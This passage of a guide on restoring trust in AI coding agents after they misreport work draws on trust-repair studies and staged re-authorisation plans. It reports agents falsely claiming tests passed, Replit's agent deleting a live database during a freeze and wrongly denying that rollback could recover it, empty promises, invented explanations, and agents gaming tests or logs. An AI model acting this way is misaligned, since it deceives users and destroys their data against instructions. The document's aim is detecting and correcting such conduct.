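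Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because participants rated the chatbot, Drew, only at the end. Trust might have fallen in all three groups, but least in the group where Drew corrected itself. That group also saw Drew reach the right answer by argument, which was evidence of ability that the other groups didn't get. One participant inferred that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", although the experimenters had scripted both the error and the correction.

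A smaller experiment with robots supports the same conclusion. In *Oops, I Did It Again* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people worked with a robot on a physical task and rated it higher when it showed that it was aware of its failures.

Neither experiment covers an agent that admits a falsehood only after the user has found it. An admission that late isn't evidence that the agent can detect its own errors. The shipping agent can no longer show this ability with the test claim, but it can still check the rest of the report and point out anything else that the log doesn't support. Coding agents seldom do this unprompted, judging by the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed.

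### Should the agent or the company apologise?

The experiments described so far don't compare an apology from an agent with one from the company that makes it. The closest thing to a statement from a source other than the agent is the web page in Sen and Lee's experiment, which corrected a fact but contained no apology.

Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants how much control chatbots have over what they do and how responsible they are for it. In their explanations, about 39% said that a chatbot is only code, and 31% pointed to the people who build or use it. To people who think this way, an apology from the agent may seem to come from the wrong party.

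How human the agent seems could also matter. Ashktorab and colleagues cite an experiment by Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song in which human-like agents restored more trust by blaming themselves, and machine-like agents by blaming outside circumstances. A company shouldn't choose what to blame for an error on that basis, but the result suggests that an apology that works for one product could fail for another.

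The philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology suggests how to divide the task between the agent and the company. As Ashktorab and colleagues summarise it, the person apologising should, among other things, acknowledge the facts, be the one responsible for the wrong and commit to reform. An agent is well placed to acknowledge the facts because it is already in the conversation where the false report appeared. It usually can't commit to reform because it doesn't control its own training or the tools that record its work. The company does, so it should make any promise of change, and only once there is a change to describe.

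### Matching the response to the claim

The right response depends on what the agent claimed, how the user interprets the falsehood and what anyone can prove. In the table, "experiment" means that people in at least one study responded better to this kind of statement than to an alternative. Participants judged job candidates, robots and chatbots, so applying any of the results to coding agents is an inference.

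| Type of claim | User's reading | Available proof | Suitable response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as running tests | Mistake | The log shows that it never happened | Admit it, apologise and say which work is still sound | Experiment for apologising instead of denying; inference for the rest |
| Action | Dishonesty | The log shows that it never happened | Give the same response, but don't expect it to restore belief in the agent's honesty | Experiment |
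| Action | Mistake or dishonesty | The log shows that it did happen | Deny the accusation and show the log entry | Experiment for denying; inference for showing the entry |
| Result, such as a working fix | Unsure | Nobody has checked | Say that the result is unconfirmed, then check it | Experiment against refusing to comment; inference for the rest |
| Cause of a fault | Mistake | A new test points to another cause | Withdraw the old explanation and show the test | Inference |
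| Ability, such as taking screenshots | Mistake | The agent's tools show that the claim was wrong | Correct the claim and demonstrate the ability or admit the limit | Inference |
| Any | None, because she hasn't noticed | The agent finds the error itself | Correct it in the conversation without waiting for a challenge | Experiment |

The first two rows list the same response, an apology, whether the user sees the misdescription as a mistake or a lie. Kim and colleagues are best known for showing that the two call for different responses, but their recommendation to deny lies depended on doubt about guilt. A complete log removes that doubt, so the user's interpretation affects how much an apology is likely to achieve more than it affects whether to apologise.

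For the falsely reported tests, the agent could write:

> I reported that I had run the tests and that all 48 passed, but the command log contains no test run. I'm sorry for reporting a check I hadn't made. You have since run the tests and they all passed, so you don't need to redo the shipping code because of this. I don't know why I made the false report, and I might make another. The next time I report a test result, you can check the log for the run before relying on it.

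The agent should apologise because, in the experiment with the accountancy board's ruling, guilty candidates who had apologised did better than those who had denied the accusation. Leaving out a cause and a promise is an inference. The developer might prefer an explanation, but the agent has no evidence for one, and a promise would ask her to trust its word about its future behaviour. The apology's last sentence gives her something to do when the next report arrives. The agent should repeat that sentence then, with a link to the log entry, since she may have forgotten the apology when she has to decide whether to believe a new test result.

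## Correcting what users believe the agent can do

A user can regain trust in an agent without correcting the belief that misled her. This may have happened to the drivers who heard only "I'm sorry" in the experiment by Rogers and colleagues. The shipping developer could accept her agent's apology and still believe that it can run tests in her project, when the project's settings don't let it run any commands. She would then ask it for tests again and might get another invented result. She needs an accurate understanding of what the agent can do, whether that raises or lowers her trust.

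### The rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes.

Replit has a rollback function that returns a project to an earlier state. According to Lemkin's posts, which appear in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), the agent told him that rollbacks did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked.

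Most of the false self-descriptions in coding sessions exaggerate success. In this one, an agent that had just admitted deleting the data claimed a limit that did not exist. A user who had learned only to discount an agent's claims of success would probably have believed it and given up on recovering the data.

Lemkin could have checked the claim without the agent. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverts. SaaStr reports that the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, so it may not have had this information.

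Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr, Replit also gave the agent the documentation it had lacked.

These changes made some false beliefs true. A user who had assumed that the agent couldn't damage live data during development would be right, by default, after the separation. But a product change doesn't correct a user who still believes what the agent told him about rollbacks. Replit also didn't fix everything. Lemkin went back to using the agent, and on 20 July it broke another freeze seconds after he had complained that nobody could enforce one.

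Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that if he had understood this better he would have challenged the agent's claim. Challenging claims is useful, but believing that all AIs lie doesn't help him choose which ones to challenge first. The incident supports a narrower belief, that this agent was an unreliable source on what its platform could do. Someone who believes that will check the agent's claims about backups, permissions and recovery, but will have no new reason to doubt its account of other work, such as a change to a web page.

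### What a correction has to contain

A correction should state the false claim, what is true instead, the conditions under which it is true, and how the user can check. For Lemkin, Replit could have written:

> A rollback can restore your database, although the agent told you it could not. It reaches your live data because your app uses one database for both development and live use. A rollback undoes everything since the point you choose, including your own edits, so you'll need to copy anything you want to keep first. You can check this by restoring a point from before the deletion and looking for a record you know was there.

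The sentence about the single database matters because a correction that leaves out its conditions can create another false belief. The documentation described rollback as affecting the development environment, and rollback presumably restored Lemkin's live records only because they shared a database with the development data. Once Replit had separated the two, a user who had learned only that "rollbacks restore the database" could no longer assume that this included live data.

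Yang and colleagues similarly propose that a correction to a work report should name the claim it revises, keep the work that the evidence supports, and state what remains to be done and which record would confirm it. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, but one button had received only the supporting code. A good correction would flag that button and keep the rest of the claim. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the falsehood, but it could lead the user to redo sound work.

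The agent also has to correct the false claim everywhere it appears. When an agent miscounted a user's pending to-do items, it had to correct the total in both the conversation and a status file, then deliver the corrected file to the shared project. Otherwise a colleague, or the next agent to resume the work, could have relied on the old number. Yang and colleagues present these as design proposals and have not tested whether they change what users do.

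Replit's current documentation shows what a checkable statement can look like. It gives two ways to confirm which database a published app uses. Users can paste a prompt into the agent, which runs three checks, or open the live database themselves and look for a record from their app. After an agent has misdescribed a database, the second method is better because it doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

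According to the documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, where very recent changes can take a moment to appear. A user who knows this won't conclude that a new record is lost just because the agent can't find it.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

An agent can make new false claims while correcting a user's beliefs. A natural example is "I will remember next time", which is false if nothing stores the lesson.

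*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry out. People usually break a promise some time after making it, but an empty commitment is impossible to keep from the start, so anyone who knows how the agent is set up can recognise it immediately.

Tang, Shen and colleagues gave models 293 requests to do something later, such as remembering a shellfish allergy for the next conversation. When the models had no tools and no information about what would persist, four small open-weight models promised to do what they couldn't, or claimed they already had, in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%. It also judged all the responses, including its own, so its true rate may be somewhat higher.

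Other versions of the test provided a tool the model could use to keep its promise, such as a memory it could write to. Every model, including the strongest, still made some promises without using the tool. A user who hears "I'll remember" should therefore look for the saved note, even if she knows the agent has a memory.

Saving an instruction may not be enough either. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit's agent admitted violating a directive in its file of standing instructions to make no changes without permission. Lemkin had also repeated his instruction eleven times in capital letters. So an agent's promise to remember leaves open both whether it will have the instruction next time and whether anything will make it comply.

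Replit's decision to give its agent better documentation should help with the first kind of error, where the agent doesn't know its own situation. In the experiment, the small models' failures on impossible requests fell by nearly half when they were given a short statement of what they could and couldn't do after the conversation. The statement made no difference when a scheduling tool was available. Telling a model about its situation seems to reduce false promises, but not to make the model more likely to act when it can.

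None of these requests came from a user who had just caught a false report, so the percentages don't measure how often agents make empty promises in apologies.

### Explanations invented afterwards

A user may accept "I skipped the tests because I was rushing" as an honest admission because a person in the same position could easily have been rushing. Replit's agent gave Lemkin a similar explanation when it wrote that it "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database. A log could show whether a query had come back empty just before the deletion, but not whether anything in the agent resembled panic. The cause Replit could address was the agent's direct access to live data.

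It would be wrong to dismiss everything models say about their own behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model answered a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer about a similar patient who differed in at most two details. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

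(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 30% of the possible improvement, or 9 of 30 percentage points.

Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement, across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. A model's explanations of itself were also slightly more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

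However, some explanations led all the observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 15% for the smallest model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

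These models were explaining routine judgements, not mistakes. A smaller test suggests that explanations of mistakes may be worse. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), models had to explain 20 demonstrably wrong actions by another agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of them, and Gemini justified 19, for instance by presenting a wrong action as caution about costs. The models are old and were not explaining their own actions, so current agents may do better. But the result is consistent with a problem in asking "Why did you do that?", which invites a reason whether or not there was a good one.

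The developer can check the agent's explanation by turning it into a prediction, as Mayne and colleagues did. If the agent skipped the tests because it was rushing, it should run them when the task is short and nobody has mentioned a deadline. She can give it several such tasks in a copy of the project and check the log to see whether it ran the tests. If it still skipped them, rushing was not the explanation, or at least not all of it. Until she has tried this, she should record the stated cause as a guess.

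### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also mislead by being convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people with a high-school education to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The participants were split into five groups of 25, which saw different kinds of explanation.

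| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

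Participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards to defend that answer. People who read it also accepted wrong answers most often. A user who feels she finally understands why an agent made a false report could be similarly misled.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and was 43.9% among those who read a one-sided explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations and displayed reasoning increase false trust. The one-sided explanation made people accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those they accepted.

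They also say that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full reasoning produced an equally large difference between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. People shown arguments on both sides did accept wrong answers least often, which matters most when accepting one is harmful. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 46.9% and 58.0% could be due to chance.

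With that caution, a correction should arguably include contrary evidence. If the developer's agent says its settings kept it from running the tests, it should add that the settings don't explain why it reported a result. The developer can then see how much of the explanation the evidence supports.

A company might instead explain in general terms what its system can do. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) tested this at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The researchers showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which was answered wrongly. Each participant received either confidence scores, explanations of the system's capabilities, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. After every answer, participants rated their trust in the model and the reliability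 of that answer.

Trust fell immediately after the error and recovered far more slowly than perceived reliability. With all three aids, it recovered quickly at first and then more slowly. Some participants still expressed distrust at the end, despite the later correct answers. Since everyone received one of the aids, we can't tell whether any of them worked better than no aid.

The result is discouraging for a company that hopes to restore trust by describing what its system can do. It is weaker evidence about whether such descriptions improve users' understanding of the system, because the ratings didn't measure what participants had learned. Someone who learns that a model is weak on certain topics may reasonably trust it less.

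### One developer's beliefs, before and after

Suppose the shipping developer finds that the project's settings prevent the agent from running commands. She now knows why no tests ran, but not why the agent reported that all 48 had passed. She compares the rest of its report with the files it changed and finds no other false claims.

| Before the discovery | After the correction | How she can check |
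|---|---|---|
| The agent can run tests in this project | It can't under the current settings | Open the project's permissions |
| If it reports a test run, it ran the tests | It may report a run that never happened | Look for the run in the command log |
| If I tell it to run tests, it will remember next time | It will have the instruction only if something stores it, and may still not follow it | Find the saved instruction, then check the log |
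| It reports results accurately unless a tool breaks | Nobody knows yet why it invented this result | Try it on copies of the project with different settings |
| It can write correct shipping code | No change, since all 48 tests passed when she ran them | Run the tests |
| It describes its file edits accurately | No change, since this report matched the files | Compare the next report with the changed files |
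| Passing tests don't prove that every shipping cost is right | No change | Calculate a few unusual orders by hand |

The last three rows belong in the correction because distrust can spread to tasks that the falsehood has no bearing on. If the developer hears only what was wrong, she has to guess how much else to doubt. "No change" means only that this discovery is no reason to revise the belief, which may still be wrong.

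Her team can test the correction by asking her to predict what will happen in a second project, where the agent has permission to run commands. If she says it can't run tests there, she has learned the first row but missed its condition. If she says its test reports there must be accurate, she has assumed that the missing permission caused the false report, which nobody has shown. The best answer is that it can run the tests, but that she would check the log before believing it had.

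## Rebuilding reliance through checked work

A developer who has an accurate picture of her agent still has to decide how much of its next work to accept unchecked. Doing good work for a while helps the agent win back her reliance only if she can tell that the work is good. Before she discovered the misdescription, she judged that mostly from the agent's own reports.

In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people rated how much they trusted an AI's answers to 40 test questions, on a scale of 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and had sound explanations, while the other thirty were wrong and had explanations written to persuade. When people judged an answer by its explanation, trust averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When they relied on what they already knew about the subject, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47. An AI that started giving better answers would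 have gained almost no trust from people who judged by its explanations, because they couldn't see the improvement.

### How much a success report is worth

Suppose an agent completes 80 of every 100 tasks and reports success on all 80. If it also reports success on half of its 20 failures, it makes 90 success reports, of which 80 are true. A success report then raises the chance that a task was completed from 80% to 89%. If the agent reports success on all 20 failures as well, the chance stays at 80%, so the report gives the developer no new information.

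*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved only 44%. Because this model always submitted something, a user could not tell from a submission whether the task was solved.

A developer who has caught one false success report doesn't know how often her agent reports failures as successes. She can't learn this from twenty more success reports, since an agent that always reports success would produce the same twenty. She needs to check some of them independently.

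### The Beta model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple model of how trust changes with experience. A person keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. The two weights can differ, and so can the starting totals, which represent what the person expected before any experience. The model is named after the Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1 and has an average of a ÷ (a + b).

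Suppose the shipping developer starts with *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, so her trust is 0.90, and then catches a false report. If a failure has the same weight as a success, 1, her trust falls to 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. If it has a weight of 10, her trust falls to 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45. The table shows how her trust recovers if every later experience is good.

| Successes since the false report | Trust if a failure weighs 1 | Trust if a failure weighs 10 |
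|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Trust of 0.90 requires *a* to be nine times *b*, so each point added to *b* takes nine successes to undo. The first case therefore takes 9 successes and the second takes 90. The weights are invented for illustration.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. Failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did. The researchers sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers", so a team shouldn't expect all its users to regain trust in the same pattern.

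The model also predicts where trust will settle in the long run. If *r* is the share of tasks on which the machine succeeds, trust approaches:

r × success weight ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With equal weights, this is *r*, so trust settles at the machine's reliability. If failures weigh ten times as much as successes, trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.47. Such an agent has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of producing the 90 successes in a row that would restore trust to 0.90. A developer who weighs false reports this heavily will stay wary of the agent unless its reporting improves. That protects her from returning to unchecked use, but she may also reject a lot of good work.

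### What the model leaves out when honesty is in doubt

The model assumes that the user sees how each task turned out. Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment after the doctor has moved it. The person discovers the error on arriving at the surgery, and it counts as a failure only then. If nobody discovers that a report is false, the user counts it as a success and trusts the agent more.

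Finding one false report should therefore also make the developer doubt her earlier totals. Suppose she had accepted six of her nine successes without checking them. If she removes those six and counts the false report as one failure, with no extra weight, she has *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, and her trust is 0.60 instead of 0.82. If she then checks the six reports and finds them accurate, she can restore them and return to 0.82 without waiting for new work from the agent. Finding that some are false would be more important.

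The model also wrongly treats all successes alike. As Kim, Ferrin and colleagues argued about job candidates, dishonest people also behave well when it suits them. An agent that accurately reports passing tests gives little evidence of what it would report if they failed. Suppose the developer checks 60 test reports and finds them all accurate, but the tests failed in only six cases. She has six observations of how the agent reports bad news, and it could misreport more than a third of failures and still plausibly get all six right.

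The shipping incident also doesn't fit into a single pair of totals, because the code was a success and the report was a failure. The developer would do better to keep one pair for the agent's edits and another for its claims about tests, so that the false report lowers her trust in the claims but not in the edits.

### How trust recovered in experiments

In the doctoral thesis *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) measured trust repeatedly as people carried out simulated military missions with an AI agent. In one experiment, the agent failed to warn of an approaching enemy. Trust recovered only when the agent expressed regret, and recovered more when it also explained the failure. In another, the agent missed a hazard during a house search. Civilians, but not soldiers, lost less trust if the agent had said how certain it was when it gave the wrong advice, and regained more if it later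 apologised.

In these experiments, people who regained more trust differed from those who regained less in what the agent told them, not in how well it performed. Ratings may also recover without changing what people plan to do. In the same thesis's experiment with the explosives guide, blaming the sensor repaired the guide's benevolence rating, while admitting a deliberate choice did not. Yet participants' willingness to use the guide again did not differ significantly between the two explanations. With 44 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

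Fan and colleagues report the longest recovery curve. Average trust fell from 4.1 after one detected misleading explanation to about 2.0 after ten in a row. It rose from 4.2 to more than 5.8 after runs of sound explanations.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted a misleading explanation as "detected" if the participant gave it a trust rating of 1 to 3. People who tend to give low ratings will have long runs of detections followed by another low rating, even if their trust never changes. The rising curve has a similar problem. Each participant saw only ten sound explanations among 40 in random order, so a run of ten would almost never have occurred. The curve probably counts runs of explanations that participants trusted, whether or not they were sound.

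A more direct analysis in the same study found no build-up of trust from one question to the next. Ratings were 0.37 higher when the current explanation was sound, but the soundness of the previous one made no detectable difference. In the Beta model, each experience affects all later ones. The results may differ from the model because participants often couldn't tell sound explanations from misleading ones, and so had little to add to the totals of good and bad experiences.

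The timing of an error may also affect how well trust recovers. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) studied how timing affects people's willingness to follow AI advice. *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a laboratory study of early and late errors, found that timing no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. If this applies to agents, a developer who can choose which of an agent's claims to accept may regain trust about as well after an early false report as after a late one.

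### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

An agent can be wrong about its own work even when everything it can see supports its report. Jarmak describes a case in which an agent took over a coding task from an earlier attempt. It found a nearly finished task list and no unsaved edits, ticked off the remaining steps and declared the job complete. Neither attempt had changed anything. The task list and the clean workspace seemed to confirm each other, but both came from the same failed attempt.

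Jarmak concludes that the evidence for a claim should come from the system where the change was supposed to happen. For code, this means comparing the versions before and after the work and running the tests on the new one. For a change to a database's structure, someone should inspect the resulting structure and try it on an isolated copy. For a cloud setting, they should read the setting back from the cloud provider. A second summary by the same agent is not independent evidence. Jarmak acknowledges that the support for this advice is thin, consisting of one practitioner's account and Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions.

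After a false report about tests, the shipping agent's next report could read:

> Orders over 30 kg now use the new shipping rate. The test server ran all 48 tests on this version, and all passed except the one for overseas returns. The server's record of the run is linked here. I have not fixed the failure or checked how the new price appears at checkout.

The developer can confirm the result from a record that the agent didn't write. The failed test is also better evidence of the agent's honesty than another clean result would have been, because the agent reported bad news.

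Independent checks can fail too. Jarmak built a check to stop an agent from changing code until it had reproduced the bug, but the check blocked nothing when a program it needed was missing. Before relying on a test server, the developer should give it a version that ought to fail, confirm that it does, and confirm that the agent can't edit the server's records.

### What happens when a second AI does the checking

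A team may want another AI to check claims that are too complicated for a test server. Jarmak recommends giving the reviewer the requirements and the finished work, telling it that it didn't write the code, and having it test each claim. A reviewer that starts from the first agent's account is likely to repeat that agent's mistakes. Even a separate reviewer may miss the same errors as the first agent if both use similar models. The best detector described earlier missed about one unfaithful claim in eight.

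Catching an agent's errors is also different from restoring trust in it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In some groups, the adviser missed that a course was invalid. Either the adviser later caught the mistake by checking a rule book, or an AI assistant caught it, automatically or when the adviser asked it to check. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

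| Who checked the timetable | Willingness to use the adviser again after an error (1–7) | Willingness without an error (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser alone | 4.39 | 6.36 |
| AI, when the adviser asked | 4.89 | 6.10 |
| AI, automatically | 5.32 | 5.93 |

The error made people less willing to return to the adviser, even though it was always corrected in time. Their willingness fell least with automatic checking, but the differences between the types of checking could be due to chance. Catching the errors did not detectably increase trust in the AI. Participants saw the AI only once and couldn't verify its corrections, so they had little reason to trust it more.

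The party at fault here was a person, and people may judge an agent differently. If the result does carry over to agents, a team that adds a checker should expect fewer bad changes to get through but no quick recovery of trust in the original agent, because each catch shows the user another error. Slow recovery is good if the agent is still making errors, but a team that judged the checker by users' trust in the agent might wrongly conclude that the checker had failed.

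### Returning work in stages

The developer can return work to the agent in stages instead of either checking everything forever or simply trusting it again. Jarmak proposes widening an agent's authority for one type of action at a time, with a separate record for each type. Hundreds of successful service restarts don't show whether the agent can safely change passwords. Some actions should always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record is.

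The plan below adapts this idea to the shipping agent. Nobody has tested it, and the numbers are starting points.

| Stage | Work the agent does | What the developer checks | When to move up | When to move down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Practice | Tasks in a copy of the shop, including some where the tests fail or can't run | Every claim | After 20 accurate reports of bad news | Stay here until someone fixes the cause |
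| 2. Full checking | Small changes that are easy to undo | Every claim | After 60 accurate reports of this type | After any claim that the records contradict |
| 3. Sampling | Larger changes of the same type | Every test claim, automatically, and one in five of the other reports | Never to zero checking | After any claim that the records contradict |

The first tasks should be frequent, easy to undo and easy to check. Frequent tasks build a record quickly, and the developer loses little if one goes wrong. Changing a label on the checkout page is a better start than changing how the shop charges customers' cards.

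**How many clean reports are enough.** The 60 reports in stage 2 come from a calculation about costs. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and accepting a false report costs five hours of repairs. Checking every report is worthwhile as long as more than 5% of them are false, because 5% of five hours is 15 minutes. The developer therefore needs reasonable evidence that the rate is below 5%. After *n* accurate reports in a row, the highest false-report rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is:

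1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 26% after 10 reports, 14% after 20 and 5% after 60. An agent that misreports a quarter of its work would still produce ten good reports in a row about one time in 18, though such a run may feel like a recovery. If she would lose more than five hours to each false report, she needs a longer run.

Sixty checks may take one person months. Colleagues who use the same agent on similar work can pool their results, so that five people need only 12 each. Online marketplaces similarly let buyers see the reputation of sellers they have never dealt with. *TIP* (2023), a later model of trust in teams of several people and robots, draws on this comparison. The colleagues should pool only reports that someone has checked. Otherwise, the agent could gain a good reputation from unverified claims.

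**What to sample.** In stage 3, the developer should choose reports at random after the agent has written them. If she opens only those that look suspicious, she will miss false reports that are written confidently. If she opens one in five, she has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten false reports. But if false reports keep coming, she will accept an average of four before she catches the first. Sampling therefore suits work where a single false report does limited damage. When a machine can check a claim with almost no effort, as the test server can, there is no reason to check only a sample.

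An agent's record should show whether its reports were accurate, not how often the developer approved them. Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to give an agent more authority once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the figure. A hurried reviewer approves more actions, whatever the quality of the work. The record should also include tasks the agent abandoned and problems that appeared weeks later, since leaving them out would make the agent look better than it is.

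The developer also needs to see this record as she works. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI teammates, recommends showing where an AI has succeeded and failed in each subject throughout the collaboration, instead of a fixed summary at the start. For the shipping agent, a line beside each report might read: "Claims about edits: 41 of 41 accurate. Claims about tests: 17 of 18 accurate."

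**When to move back.** If one of the agent's claims about tests is contradicted, users should go back to fully checking its claims about tests, but not its claims about edits. An unsupported claim also counts as a failure, even if it turns out to be true, as the first shipping report did. The agent should also return to stage 2 when it gets a new model, new tools or new standing instructions, because the old record describes a different system. Misbehaviour in coding sessions often carries over to the next session in the same project, so a new session alone is no reason to move up a stage.

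An agent may report more carefully in the practice stage if it recognises a test, so the team should make practice tasks look like ordinary work. In her own test instructions, Jarmak avoids words that suggest an evaluation. If the agent still recognises the test, the full checking in stage 2 gives some protection because those tasks are real.

### When false reports repeat

In the simulated warehouse described earlier, Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that picked three wrong boxes and responded to each mistake with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after repeated mistakes, and denials were the least effective.

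This is partly how it should be, because a robot that gets three boxes in ten wrong hasn't earned back the trust it began with, and a statement that restored that trust would have misled people. The statements also become less believable with repetition, since a robot that promises to do better after each mistake has broken that promise twice by the third wrong box.

Unlike these participants, a developer will notice a second false report only if she is still checking. Once she finds one, another apology gives her no reason to expect the next report to be accurate. The team should ask what changed after the first incident. If nothing did, a second false report was to be expected, and the team still has to fix the cause. If the company said it had fixed the problem, either the fix was incomplete or there is another cause, and the agent should go back to practice tasks until someone knows which.

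### When to restrict or replace the agent

Restricting the agent is enough if its false claims are all of one kind and the developer can get the same information elsewhere. For example, the shipping agent could keep writing code while the developer gets the test results from the test server.

The developer should also restrict the permissions of an agent that misreports its work so that it can't take irreversible actions without approval, because she can't rely on it to tell her when something has gone wrong. Jarmak cites a practitioner's account from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a live database in nine seconds. The owner could not recover the backups because the agent's credentials gave access to those too. An instruction not to delete anything would not have removed that access.

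Replacing the agent makes sense when checking its work takes more time than it saves. Suppose a task takes the developer an hour by hand. With the agent, she spends 10 minutes giving instructions and 20 minutes checking, and does the task herself if the work is wrong. The agent saves time as long as it fails on fewer than half of its tasks. If checking takes 45 minutes, the agent saves time only if it fails on fewer than about 8%. A false report can make an agent not worth using even if its code is as good as before, because she can no longer rely on its reports to shorten her checks.

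She should stop using the agent immediately if it alters the evidence she judges it by, for example by editing a log or rewriting a test so that it passes. Successful checks, however many, are weak evidence if the agent can influence their results.

A new agent has no record yet. It may run on the same underlying model as the old one and make the same false claims. Users may also distrust it because of the old one. In the experiment with the explosives guide, Kox told participants that they would have a different partner on the second mission, but they still rated that partner lower on average than the first. Those who heard about the faulty sensor first, for instance, gave average ratings of 3.6 on the first mission and 3.2 on the second. The developer should start the new agent on practice tasks and use its checked reports to decide how quickly it moves on.

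## Recognising blanket distrust

After catching a false report about tests, the shipping developer should check more than before, so extra checking alone doesn't show that she distrusts the agent too much. To tell whether she does, she needs a standard for how much checking the agent's record justifies.

### When a check is worth making

The comparison of costs behind the 60 reports in stage 2 also works as a general rule. A check is worthwhile when the chance of a false report, multiplied by the cost of accepting one, exceeds the cost of the check:

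*p* × *L* > *c*

If a user needs 6 minutes to check a report and loses 60 by accepting a false one, checking saves her time on average when more than 10% of reports are false. The 60 minutes should include only the time she saves by finding the falsehood early. If a bug takes 20 minutes to fix whenever she finds it, those 20 minutes don't count.

Suppose she estimates that 20% of the agent's claims about tests are false, but only 3% of its claims about file edits. Checking 100 claims about tests takes 600 minutes and saves 1,200. Checking 100 claims about edits also takes 600 minutes but saves only 180, so this overcorrection wastes seven hours. She can't tell from single checks which kind of checking is excessive, because even with the test claims, 80 of the 100 checks will find nothing wrong.

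More checking is often right by this standard. Yang and colleagues found a rate of 37%, well above the 10% threshold, although a minor exaggeration would waste much less than an hour.

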